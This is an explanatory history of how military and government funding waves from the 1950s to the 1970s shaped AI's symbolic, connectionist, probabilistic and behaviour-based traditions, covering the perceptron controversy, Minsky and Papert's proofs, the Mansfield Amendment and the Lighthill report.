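# How funding booms and busts shaped which AI research traditions survived

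## The four traditions and the people who paid for them

The name "artificial intelligence" (AI) dates from the mid-1950s, when four researchers asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Since then the field has had four main traditions: symbolic AI, connectionism, probabilistic AI and, from the 1980s, behaviour-based AI. Their followers disagree about what a machine needs in order to be intelligent, and they have competed for the same grants, students and university posts.

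For decades, governments, above all the US military, paid for most AI research. Large companies have since taken over much of the funding. Both have spent in waves, and a common claim is that these waves decided which traditions survived, with sponsors choosing among them largely regardless of merit. The claim is plausible, but there are many arguments against it. Testing it requires establishing what the traditions were, who paid for them, and what "merit" and "survival" could mean.

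### One letter, four methods

Take a small task. A camera photographs a single handwritten character, and a machine must decide whether it is the letter A.

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules that a program manipulates by logic and search. To recognize the letter A in a picture, for example, a programmer writes a rule that an A is two slanted strokes that meet at the top and a bar that joins them partway down. The program finds the strokes in the picture, turns them into symbols ("stroke 1 leans right", "stroke 3 is level") and searches for a way to fit those symbols to the rule. When it fails to recognize an A with a rounded top, the programmer adds another rule.

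Connectionists build a network of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, instead of writing a description of the letter. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the strength, or "weight", of that connection, adds up the products, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. The researcher shows the network many pictures labelled "A" or "not A", and a learning procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network answers wrongly. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a study of the long dispute between these first two traditions, describes the difference as one between programming a symbolic system and training a neural network.

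The probabilistic approach calculates how likely a character is to be an A. Suppose that 8 percent of characters are As, and that 90 percent of As and 10 percent of other characters have a crossbar. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability using new evidence, the probability that a character with a crossbar is an A is 0.08 × 0.9 / (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.1), or about 44 percent. If the character also has a pointed top, as 80 percent of As and 5 percent of other characters do, the probability rises to about 93 percent, provided the two features occur independently among As and among other characters. In a real system, researchers estimate these figures from data or ask an expert for them.

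Builders in behaviour-based AI, the youngest of the four traditions, would mount the camera on a small robot instead of using the photograph. They would give the robot a few sense-and-act routines that run in parallel: one keeps the camera over dark ink, another turns the robot when the line bends, and a third backs it out of dead ends. The robot stores no image of the page and no definition of an A. At most, its builders could attach a response to the sequence of turns that an A produces.

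The task suits this last tradition badly, but a race across a cluttered room would probably have suited the symbolic program just as badly. Any comparison of the traditions' results therefore depends partly on who chose the task, and that has often been the sponsor.

The traditions also overlap more than the example suggests. Connectionists and probabilists both build systems that learn from labelled data. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, points out that many people whose work belongs to the probabilistic tradition did not think of themselves as AI researchers. They were statisticians, information theorists and electrical engineers, and much of today's speech recognition descends from their early work. A field like theirs, outside AI but willing to house an AI tradition, is a host discipline. A tradition with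 a host discipline could continue after losing the support of AI's sponsors.

### Why so few people paid

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh gives three reasons why AI was so exposed to the decisions of a few government agencies. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, the research needed large and expensive computers, and for its first few decades the field produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

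Haigh thinks the last reason is perhaps the most important, but the second probably did more to separate the traditions from one another. The Logic Theorist, which many people regard as the first successful AI program, proved theorems in symbolic logic on a computer that the US Air Force had paid for at its California think tank, the RAND Corporation. Symbolic researchers and their students continued to have privileged access to such machines. But according to Olazaran, the neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute got its first digital computer for simulations only in June 1964, late in its project.

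Private money came first. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, although one of its directors was sceptical. The grant mainly covered the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid for the people they sent. IBM seemed a natural long-term sponsor because its researchers had helped write the Dartmouth proposal and it later welcomed John McCarthy, the workshop's main organiser, to its laboratories. But around 1960 an internal IBM report recommended strongly against broad support for AI.

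That left the armed forces, whose first arrangements were modest and informal. In 1957 McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two young mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a verbal agreement with the director of a military-funded electronics laboratory there. They got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they helped to supervise six graduate students the laboratory had agreed to support. One of the world's leading AI laboratories grew out of this agreement.

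Funding for AI grew sharply after the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the 1970s) opened an office for computing research in 1962. The US government had founded ARPA, a Pentagon agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. One of the office's first large awards created Project MAC at MIT, whose main purpose was to let many people share one computer. The National Research Council reports that about a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, "with few specific objectives". That is roughly $770,000 a year to one university, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. In another chapter of the same history, the council gives the AI laboratory's receipts through Project MAC as $1 million but doesn't specify a period, so the annual figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

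ARPA supplied about 75 percent of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to the usual estimate, which comes from James Fleck, a historian of the AI community quoted by Olazaran. The figure depends on what counts as AI, and presumably leaves out statisticians and engineers who did not use the name. Computing research in general also depended on federal money, though less heavily. Federal money made up roughly 70 percent of all university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering, according to the National Academies' summary of the 1999 study. AI differed in that most of its federal money came from a single office.

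The sums were large for the researchers but tiny for the Pentagon. ARPA's computing office had $15 million in 1965, while SAGE, the air-defence network the US finished in 1963, cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. When a field takes up so little of a sponsor's budget, the sponsor can raise or cut the field's funding for unrelated reasons, such as a war, a new law or a new director. The result is a funding shock, a sudden large change in a field's funding that its own results did not cause.

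### Small grants and large ones

The military also funded AI through the Office of Naval Research (ONR), founded in 1946 to maintain the wartime partnership between scientists and the armed forces. In the 1950s, the ONR was known for asking few questions about applications. It usually backed individual scientists. Marshall Yovits, who handled some of its early AI grants, told Olazaran that the office rarely supported big projects and that its programmes were meant to get key people's work going. His colleague Marvin Denicoff remembered ONR awards of $40,000 or $50,000 at a time when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands, or millions.

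ARPA funded groups, and Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office in the later 1960s, could not recall one case in which it had funded a lone researcher. He reasoned that individuals could find support in many other places, and he thought the tenfold improvements he wanted required teams. A programme manager with an idea had to persuade two people, the head of the office and the head of the agency. Awards ran for several years and went to a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Research Council credits this stability with supporting many graduate students through their doctorates, but it also notes that ARPA did little to help them continue the same work at other universities.

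The system was also rather cosy. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money, later went back to run Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Heads of the office could pick their own successors. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, still calls ARPA's early record in computing spectacular, with the internet and computer graphics among its results.

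ONR and ARPA were more alike than a contrast between careful scientists and careless insiders would suggest. Both let their programme managers choose what to fund, while the civilian National Science Foundation relied on peer review, in which outside scientists judge proposals. ONR could also spend heavily. In 1949 a single MIT computer, Whirlwind, took nearly 65 percent of ONR's budget for mathematics research. The two offices cooperated, too. ONR would place a small contract with a promising researcher, and ARPA would then take over the projects that deserved more money.

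Different traditions could share a patron. ONR helped pay for the early symbolic work of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at Carnegie and of Minsky at MIT, as well as for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early neural network. With ARPA's support, a line of research could build a laboratory, buy computers and train a generation of students, while one that had only ONR money stayed about the size of a professor's research group. Taylor's assumption that individuals could find money elsewhere was wrong for work that needed a big machine.

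### Survival and merit

An "AI winter" is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The term is an analogy with nuclear winter. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the two major winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93, and also lists smaller episodes, including the abandonment of connectionism in 1970. Other traditions were still receiving money at that time, so a single tradition can have a winter even while the field as a whole is booming.

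Measuring whether a tradition survived takes more than funding figures, since a tradition can lose its largest grants and still gain researchers. The number of researchers matters too, as do university posts, because professors train their successors. Textbooks and standard anthologies show what newcomers learn to regard as the subject, and the most important early anthology, *Computers and Thought* (1963), left out neural network papers. Working systems can outlast all of these, sometimes under another name. Bernard Widrow, for example, gave up on neural network machines in the 1960s but used a learning rule from that work in antennas and telephone systems.

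Merit is harder to assess because the word can mean either the results a method could show at the time or what it could do once computers and data had grown. Yovits said that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" because the means of building what he had in mind did not exist, and that a large machine would have been pointless even with the money. A funder who turned Rosenblatt down could have been right about the results and wrong about the potential. Calling such a decision "regardless of merit" is unfair if merit means what anyone could have known in 1965. The charge is stronger if merit means what neural networks eventually did, but it then blames the funder for failing to foresee several decades of progress in hardware.

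Olazaran would reject the whole exercise. He adopts a sociological view on which evidence is always open to more than one reading, and the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the controversy ending, so it cannot explain why the controversy ended. If so, merit is not independent of the alliances, including those with funders, that settled the matter. This seems too strong. A method rejected in 1969 can be run again on a better computer in 1989, and whether it recognises the letters does not depend on who won the first time. Still, people learn a method's later potential only if somebody eventually funds another attempt, and nobody knows how many abandoned ideas would have done well with a second chance.

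Two terms from economics describe how an early decision might persist after the reasons for it are gone. Path dependence means that early, partly accidental events have a lasting effect on which option wins; economists have a formal model of it. Lock-in means that switching to a rival has become too costly, even if the rival would be better. Either could arise in AI. A laboratory with a computer gets results, the results bring in another grant, and its graduates go on to write the textbooks and advise the agencies. Licklider's ties to MIT are the sort of accident that could start such a process, but MIT already had some of the strongest computing researchers in the country, which is a good reason to fund it.

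The earliest evidence is mixed on whether funding followed results or results followed funding. By about 1960, before ARPA had opened its computing office, the symbolic groups at Carnegie, RAND and MIT had built impressive programs on small budgets, so the large funding went to people who already had results. But those groups had military backing and access to scarce computers from the start, so even their first results had outside support. Colin Garvey, writing in Technology's Stories, adds a third possibility, that funders followed promises. He argues that the promises made in AI's first two booms were many, rarely kept, and essential to the funding.

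Denicoff, who spent some three decades at ONR, doubted that money explained as much as disappointed researchers believed. In his experience, a programme made 80 or 90 percent of its progress in the first few years, and he had often heard people say that one more year, or one more million dollars, would have done it. He had an interest in believing this, since he was among those who had declined to fund them. His rule can still be checked against cases, and the perceptron is a natural first one because the same navy office funded both Rosenblatt and his symbolic rivals in the late 1950s.

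## The perceptron and the choice of symbolic AI, 1957 to 1971

Frank Rosenblatt earned a doctorate in psychology at Cornell University in 1956 and joined the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. There, with funding from the Office of Naval Research, he developed the perceptron, which learned to sort pictures into categories. By the time he died in a sailing accident in 1971, the other two main American neural network projects had ended, and most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end.

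One explanation for the choice of symbolic AI is that perceptrons failed because of their technical limits, and that Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved it in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Olazaran argues instead that the symbolic researchers had the money and standing to decide what the book meant. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the perceptron could do.

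### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt's first full machine, the room-sized Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. The sensors fed 512 association units, each of which took signals from at most 40 sensors and switched on if enough of the right ones were lit. These connections never changed. Rosenblatt wired them at random because he thought the brain's fine wiring was random too. The machine learned by adjusting the next set of connections, which ran from the association units to eight response units. Each of these connections had a weight, which the machine stored as the position of a small motor-driven electrical control.

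A response unit outputs 1 if its weighted total reaches the threshold, and otherwise 0. The weights stay the same after a correct answer. If a unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the machine adds a fixed amount to the weight of every connection that was carrying a signal. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the machine subtracts the same amount from those weights.

Suppose a unit with two inputs must learn "and", switching on only when both inputs are on. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.6, the threshold is fixed at 1, and each correction changes a weight by 0.5. With both inputs on, the total is 0.8, so the unit wrongly stays off, and the weights rise to 0.7 and 1.1. Now the second input alone gives 1.1, and the unit wrongly switches on. Only that input was active, so only its weight falls, to 0.6. The unit now computes "and" correctly, because both inputs together give 1.3 and neither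 alone reaches 1.

Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights performs a task, the perceptron's learning procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky did not believe this when he first heard it, and later said he had "a tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem does not cover tasks that no set of weights can perform.

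In July 1958, before the Mark 1 existed, Rosenblatt and ONR showed the press a simulation on an IBM computer. The program classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and got 97 correct. The New York Times reported that the navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The test had shown far less, because a simple perceptron compares figures by how many sensors they light in common, so it could tell left from right without recognizing a square as a shape. Rosenblatt himself wrote that after learning a square on the left, the machine would not recognize one on the right that lit none of the same sensors.

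Exaggeration can't explain why neural networks lost their sponsors if symbolic AI was oversold as much and gained them, though many later accounts blame these headlines for what happened to neural networks. Rosenblatt himself complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also oversold symbolic AI, announcing developments that they judged to be only a decade off, and according to Technology's Stories those promises helped bring in ARPA money at unprecedented levels.

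### The exclusive-or problem

A unit that computes "exclusive-or" must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay off otherwise.

No weights allow a single unit to do this, so more training can't help. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is greater than 0. The first input alone must switch the unit on, so *a* is at least *t*, and for the same reason *b* is at least *t*. Then *a* + *b* is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the unit switches on when both inputs are on, although it should stay off.

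One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
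| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers knew all this years before 1969. J. K. Hawkins set it out in a 1961 review, with exclusive-or as the example. A person can choose the weights in the table by hand, but Hawkins pointed out that nobody had a general rule by which a network could learn them. When the output is wrong, the trainer knows what the output unit should have done and can correct its weights, but doesn't know what the hidden unit should have done.

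### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had gone to the same New York high school as Rosenblatt and had worked on neural networks before turning to symbolic programs. Papert, a South African mathematician, arrived at MIT in 1963, and the two began to study what perceptrons could and could not compute. They analysed machines with one layer of adjustable weights, like the Mark 1, and limited each association unit to input from a small part of the retina. Without this limit there would be nothing to prove, since one unit could take in the entire picture and compute the answer. They defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of retinal points connected to any one association unit.

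One of their test problems was parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd or even. With two points this is exclusive-or, and a perceptron of order 2 can solve it because an association unit wired to both points does the job of the hidden unit in the table. But Minsky and Papert proved that parity always requires an order equal to the number of points in the retina. The Mark 1 would have needed an association unit connected to all 400 sensors, ten times the machine's limit. The popular story that the perceptron fell because it couldn't handle two inputs therefore misrepresents the proof.

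Another problem was connectedness, or deciding whether the lit points form one piece. The required order grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need input from many hundreds of points.

The simplest of their proofs on connectedness deals with association units that each see only a small circle of the retina. It uses a figure in two pieces, too long for any one unit to see both ends. The figure is drawn so that a small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If the original figure gives the response unit a total that is 1 short of its threshold, the unit correctly outputs "not connected". For the unit to recognize the joined figures as connected, each change on its own must add at least 1 to the total. Because no association unit sees both ends, the effects of the two changes add up, so making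 both adds at least 2. The unit then outputs "connected", which is wrong. This is the exclusive-or argument again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

A short conventional program can test whether a figure is connected without this difficulty. It finds a lit point, marks everything connected to it, erases what it has marked and checks whether anything remains. Minsky and Papert pointed out that a serial computer needs very little memory for this, which made the comparison with symbolic programming obvious.

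David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't do these things either. Nobody can see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and the cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, that the eye can hardly tell apart. Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, so Block did not fault the perceptron for sharing these human limits.

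This is a good answer on parity but a much less convincing one on connectedness, because people constantly separate objects from their backgrounds, and Rosenblatt knew that his machines could not. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems for perceptrons and called separating figure from ground one of the two "most baffling". Rosenblatt and his critics therefore largely agreed on the results available at the time.

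Block wrote that Rosenblatt's group took the simple perceptron for "a temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback, while Minsky and Papert treated it as "the final structure". Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with many layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

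Papert later maintained that others had made too much of the book. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) pointed out that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do. He argued that AI researchers took it as proof that neural networks were bad in general because they were looking for a single mechanism to explain all intelligence, and because their need for funding encouraged sweeping claims. By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, which gave him a reason to play down the attack. But he also admitted, against his own interest, that there had been "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had acted partly because money and effort were going into what they considered misleading applications of neural networks.

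Minsky was equally frank with Olazaran, saying that by 1965 the neural network groups were trying to get money for bigger machines without seeming to make progress, so he and Papert set out to establish what was possible. Competition for funding was therefore one motive for the proofs. This does not make the proofs less valid, but it may help explain why two careful mathematicians included a guess about the rival programme's future.

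### Where the money went

Rosenblatt's support came mainly from ONR, whose grants were small next to ARPA's. During the 1960s he sought money for a much larger perceptron but did not get it from ONR, ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Denicoff, who was at ONR throughout, said he knew "for a fact" that these attempts failed well before Minsky and Papert's book.

Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell where Rosenblatt spent his last years, gave a conflicting account. He said in a memorial speech that Rosenblatt had until recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and he blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which tied Pentagon research money to military needs from the 1970 budget onwards. Both accounts could be true. Rosenblatt also ran experiments on memory in rats and a project to detect planets around other stars, so his total funding may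 have been large even though no agency would pay for a large perceptron. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the perceptron money stopped.

Politics may also have affected Rosenblatt's funding. According to Marshall Yovits, who handled the grant at ONR, Rosenblatt had some involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War and never obtained a security clearance. ONR worked with him anyway. Nobody has shown that this cost him funding elsewhere, but it can't have helped with military sponsors.

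Another group built the largest neural network machine of the period. Around 1959 Rosenblatt visited the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), looking for engineers who could improve on his motor-driven weights. Charles Rosen and Ted Brain took up the problem, at first with a small ONR grant and from 1960 with a sizeable US Army contract. Their machine, Minos, stored 6,600 adjustable weights in magnetic cores. It replaced Rosenblatt's random wiring with an array of lenses and masks that first picked out chosen features of the image, an idea the group took from new research on vision in cats and frogs.

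Little was published about what Minos could do. In one early test, the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes through the set, the machine still made about five errors per pass, and then a projector fault ended the run. It was tested only on the slides it had trained on, which is easier than recognizing new ones.

The money ran out in 1966. Rosen recalled that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time", and Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, thought they had gone about as far as they could. Neither had found a way to train more than one layer. The researchers lost faith at about the time the funding ended, so it is hard to say which did more to end the work.

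The group's next project shows a sponsor's influence more clearly. Rosen and his colleagues wanted to enter the main field of AI, and they settled on a mobile robot, later famous as Shakey, that would plan its actions with a symbolic model of its surroundings. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, who taught them LISP, the standard language of symbolic programming. Rosen said that it took another year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince "didn't like perceptrons, and that was our background". ARPA then funded the work for six or seven years. Many of the same engineers had switched to symbolic AI within the same institute, and their new work had a richer sponsor. They also had intellectual reasons for the change. Minos was stuck, and Larry Roberts at MIT had impressed them with a program that turned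 photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched these to stored shapes.

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, left neural networks with little pressure from funders, by his own account. He and his student Marcian Hoff had published their own learning rule in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. It compares the desired answer with a unit's total before the threshold is applied, and changes the weights in proportion to the difference. They built small machines that used the rule and founded a company to sell them, but few people bought one. Widrow once took a portable one to Cornell and solved a small problem on it in front of Rosenblatt. Rosenblatt's far larger perceptron struggled with the same problem, which Widrow blamed on its random wiring.

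Widrow recalled that his group then "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with more than one adjustable layer. Meanwhile the same rule, applied to a single unit without its threshold, worked very well in antennas that learned to filter out a jamming signal. This success led Widrow into signal processing. Once neural networks were out of favour, he renamed his device from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element".

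### The funders' defence

Yovits and Denicoff both thought that a bigger budget would have changed little. Yovits cited the missing hardware and ONR's view by the mid-1960s that Rosenblatt had shown his device to work in a simple way but that it had no real future. Denicoff stressed that Rosenblatt offered good traditional science but not the large practical benefits ARPA wanted. He called it "too easy an answer" to suppose that more money would have brought more progress.

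Denicoff's description of Rosenblatt is mostly fair. *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems and documents about him, reprints a 1960 answer in which he said he aimed to understand how human learning operates. But someone was considering practical uses, since the book also reproduces a design from a 1960 report on using perceptrons to interpret photographs, a task the armed forces badly wanted to automate.

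Yovits's argument about hardware is only half right. Engineers of the early 1960s could build thousands of adjustable weights, as Minos shows, and Widrow's group built a machine with 1,000. All three projects got stuck on training more than one layer, which Rosenblatt himself classed as partly a question for theory, and a machine ten times the size would have had the same problem. This supports the funders' refusal to pay for a giant perceptron, but it leaves open whether they should have paid a few more mathematicians. The missing idea was not obviously out of reach, since back-propagation, which finally trained such networks in the 1980s, generalizes the rule that Widrow and Hoff had published in 1960. That is easy to see now, but in 1965 a programme manager had three capable groups all reporting that they were stuck.

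### Who decided what the proofs meant

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how the guess about many-layered networks became common knowledge. The received view was that Minsky and Papert had shown that progress was impossible and that the approach had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this view to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authority structure and system for allocating resources. Researchers who knew the work could interpret the evidence in more than one way.

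The sequence of events gives him a good deal of support. ARPA had been building up its symbolic AI centres since the early 1960s, so Minsky and Papert were speaking for a well-funded establishment. Their arguments circulated long before their book did, because Minsky had been debating Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Rosenblatt's funding troubles began before the book came out in 1969, so the book didn't start them, but the arguments may have contributed.

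By the time *Perceptrons* came out, almost nobody was left to dispute it. Widrow considered it irrelevant because his group had already been working on more complicated networks than those it analysed, but he was busy with antennas. The SRI group had joined the symbolic camp. Rosenblatt was at Cornell building Tobermory, a perceptron that he hoped would see, hear and speak. Block's review was the closest thing to an official reply. In 1976 Newell and Simon wrote that the main remaining evidence for the symbolic approach was "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". That absence was partly a result of ARPA's choices, so it was poor evidence that the symbolic approach was right.

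Olazaran goes further and holds that nothing in the criticism was compelling in itself. This is hard to accept, because three groups with different designs ran into the same obstacle in their own laboratories, whatever Minsky thought of them. Widrow had every reason to train a second layer but could not. It was reasonable to conclude in 1966 that neural networks were stuck. No proof supported the further claim that they were "sterile", and the standing of the symbolic school probably had its greatest influence here.

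The symbolic school was more patient with its own failures than with the perceptron's. Its showpiece of the early 1970s was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even within its tiny world. SHRDLU did much more than any perceptron had, but its techniques did not extend to language in general, as researchers had hoped. Students still went on learning about it for decades, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM.

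### What the next students read

American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, and over the same period AI became a more regular part of the degree. These students read almost nothing about neural networks. Even the neighbouring subject of pattern recognition was losing its place, and according to Olazaran the main international AI conference decided in 1973 not to accept papers on it.

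Haigh counted seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Four were working at SRI, where Minos was built. The most widely used textbook, by Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, appeared in 1977 and never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, which became the main rival to Winston's, gave the subject two sentences. She wrote that none of the many attempts to build learning programs from a random network had met "with any degree of success", so she would not discuss them.

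Rich's verdict was defensible as a report on the 1960s, but such verdicts tend to be self-fulfilling. A student who believed it would not try again, and a young professor who doubted it would have had few colleagues to ask. By then telephone equipment used Widrow's learning rule, but each device needed only a single unit, and the engineers who built it did not call it AI. When Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, his course covered mainly symbolic AI and expert systems, and its assigned textbook was an updated edition of Winston's.

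## The cuts of 1966 to 1976 and whether they were a winter

Symbolic AI had beaten its main rival by 1970, but its funding was not secure. American agencies stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. Congress limited military research in 1969, Britain's research council published a damning survey of AI in 1973, and DARPA then moved money away from robots towards work with a clearer military use. These events had different causes and did very different amounts of damage, but popular histories often group them as a "first AI winter".

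### Machine translation

Military money had paid for early machine translation programs. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the work. In 1966 the committee reported that the programs were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. American funding for machine translation dried up afterwards, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM.

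This was a judgement on results at the time, and even a sympathetic witness, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, shared it. Needham, who had met the subject in the 1950s, agreed in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a collection of British papers on the state of AI, that machine translation had failed as a technology. But he denied that it had been intellectually empty. Its researchers had already understood, for example, that a program must use the meaning of a sentence while working out its grammar. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist writing in the same collection, had just presented that idea as a recent insight from AI. The cut therefore ended work that AI researchers had to repeat in part.

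A hostile panel did not always stop funding. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, led another committee that advised against research on speech recognition, but ARPA's computing office started a large speech programme in 1971.

### What Congress restricted

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic Senate majority leader, wanted the armed forces to have less influence on university science. Histories give different dates for the Mansfield Amendment. The National Research Council gives 1969, while Haigh writes that Congress restricted ARPA in 1973.

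The law supports the earlier date. The amendment is section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), approved on 19 November 1969. It barred the Pentagon from spending money authorised by that act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule applied to the whole department, not just ARPA, but covered only one budget year's money. In October 1970 Congress passed a milder version in *Public Law 91-441* (1970), under which the Secretary of Defense only had to judge that a project had a "potential relationship" to the military's work. The milder wording entered the permanent U.S. Code in 1988.

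Mansfield had claimed that the Pentagon spent $400 million a year on research unconnected with its mission. Physics Today reported in 1970 that defence officials had replied that this was their total for relatively basic research, much of it related to military needs. The cuts were far smaller. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* (1970) that the army, navy and air force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. About half of these involved money from the 1970 budget, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of that year's research funds. The navy, for instance, gave up a study of tooth decay after 14 years.

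ARPA disqualified no projects. Its director told Congress that he had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned the agency towards defence. GAO's auditors still questioned several behavioural science projects, including a plan to spend about $9.6 million on computer tools for social scientists, which they thought might suit the National Science Foundation better.

The law therefore took little or no money directly from AI laboratories that depended on ARPA, though it added paperwork, since ARPA now needed a written statement of military relevance for every project. In the same year Lawrence Roberts took over ARPA's computing office and gave AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to questions from the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Researchers felt constrained, and the National Research Council thinks that to some extent they were, but it concludes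 that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly diminished.

The amendment was harder on the armed services' own programmes. The navy disqualified 219 of its 2,493 basic research projects, almost 9 percent, so it is possible that Rosenblatt lost navy money this way. However, none of the eleven examples that GAO described is an AI project.

### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's main AI centre was the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had founded the country's oldest AI group. By the early 1970s its researchers were pressing for a PDP-10, the American computer that most US laboratories used. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was also receiving more applications for AI grants. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for advice.

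Lighthill had no background in AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, finished in July 1972, and sorted the field into three categories by purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Advanced Automation" | To replace people in particular tasks | Reading printed characters, factory assembly, working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than people had hoped |
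| B: "Bridge" activity, or "Building Robots" | To mimic human abilities in a small artificial world, and so link A and C | Hand-eye robots, programs that stack blocks, chess | Very disappointing, with no convincing reason to do it |
| C: "Computer-based" studies of the central nervous system | To explain how brains and minds work | Models of the visual cortex, memory and language | Useful, chiefly to psychologists, if tied to real data |

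Engineers could judge automation, and biologists and psychologists could judge brain research. Research bridging the two was supposed to make AI a single subject. Lighthill thought it had failed, and predicted that the field would split apart over the next 25 years.

He blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine facts grows much faster than the number of facts. Suppose a program answers a question by testing every possible chain of five facts, at a million chains a second. With 10 facts there are 100,000 chains, and the search takes a tenth of a second. With 100 facts there are 10 billion, and it takes nearly three hours. With 1,000 facts it takes about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 12 days, but it would need 32 years if the answer required a chain of six facts.

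Programmers avoid such searches by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the promising options. If a rule could narrow the 1,000 facts to the ten most relevant at each step, the search would again take a tenth of a second. Lighthill objected that people have to supply these rules, and that a program does well only in the narrow area where they have supplied many. After some 25 years of work, chess programs played like good amateurs at an English county club. He admired SHRDLU, Winograd's program that talked about blocks, but pointed out that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold even a slow conversation about a table top.

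### The replies

McCarthy answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974) that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a way of reducing it. This is correct, but it leaves open whether heuristics could ever cope with a large body of knowledge, which Sutherland said nobody could yet know.

McCarthy was more persuasive about Lighthill's categories. They left out what he considered AI's main scientific task, studying information and problem solving independently of any application and of how people or animals do it. He argued that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill asked only whether the middle category, B, helped engineers and biologists, and so assumed that it had no purpose of its own. Sutherland proposed that the B should stand for "Basic" research.

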